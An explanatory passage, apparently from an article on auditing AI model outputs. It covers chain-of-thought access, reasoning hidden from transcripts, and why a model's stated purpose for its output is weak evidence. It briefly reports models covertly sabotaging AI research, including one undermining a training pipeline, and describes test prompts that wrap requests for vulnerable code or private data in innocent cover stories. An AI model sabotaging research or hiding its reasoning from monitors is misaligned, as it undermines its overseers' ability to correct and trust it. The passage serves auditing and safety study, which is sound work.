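The auditor also needs the actual chain of thought. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against treating intermediate tokens as thoughts, points out that production models may show users only a summary. A summary may leave out more than the chain already does. Future models may also write down less of their reasoning. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps. Reasoning done this way does not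 appear in a transcript.

A model's reasons can be worth investigating even when the harm is obvious, because a model that fails to notice a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognizes it and goes ahead. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog discusses cases of models covertly sabotaging AI research, including one in which Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined a training pipeline. To work out whether a model recognized the harm, Anthropic's researchers treat its reasoning transcript cautiously and weigh it against the other actions the model could have taken. They also check how the behavior changes in similar runs or when they remove part of the setup.

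### What the output is for

When a model describes what its output is for, it often just repeats the prompt. Some of the prompts Suresh and colleagues used supplied an innocent purpose. One told the model that it was writing deliberately vulnerable code to test a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by feeding software unusual inputs, and that nobody would ever ship the code. Another presented the request for a private email address as a repair to a damaged database. These stories had no effect on the oracles because the instructions were not part of the oracles' input.

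An auditor is right to ignore what a model says about its output when the output's effect does not depend on how anyone interprets it. A C compiler discards comments, so adding "for testing only" to a program does not change its behavior. Working instructions for a weapon still work if a character in a novel recites them. A student model picked up its teacher's favorite animal from lists of numbers, and no accurate description of the lists' content would have revealed that effect.

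Framing does matter when an output affects people through what they take it to mean. "The dam has burst" could cause a panic if it appears in an emergency alert, but not if it appears in a short story that readers recognize as fiction. An insult quoted as evidence in a harassment report affects readers differently from one addressed to them. In such cases the auditor has to judge the text together with the framing that readers will see. A disclaimer that appears only in the model's hidden reasoning does not count, because it cannot change what readers understand.

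The stated purpose may also be true. Security testers need vulnerable code, and an auditor may decide that a model should write it for them. But the evidence for that decision has to come from outside the text, such as who the customer is or what restrictions apply to where the code can run. The model's statement that the code is for testing is not additional evidence if it is based only on the prompt.

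When a response's effect depends on how it is interpreted, the oracle must interpret it too. Suresh and colleagues allow a language model to serve as the oracle if it always gives the same verdict on the same response. BEAVER's bounds then apply to that model's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. Before relying on the bounds, an auditor should compare the model's verdicts with human verdicts on a sample of responses, including some that give a misleading description of their purpose.
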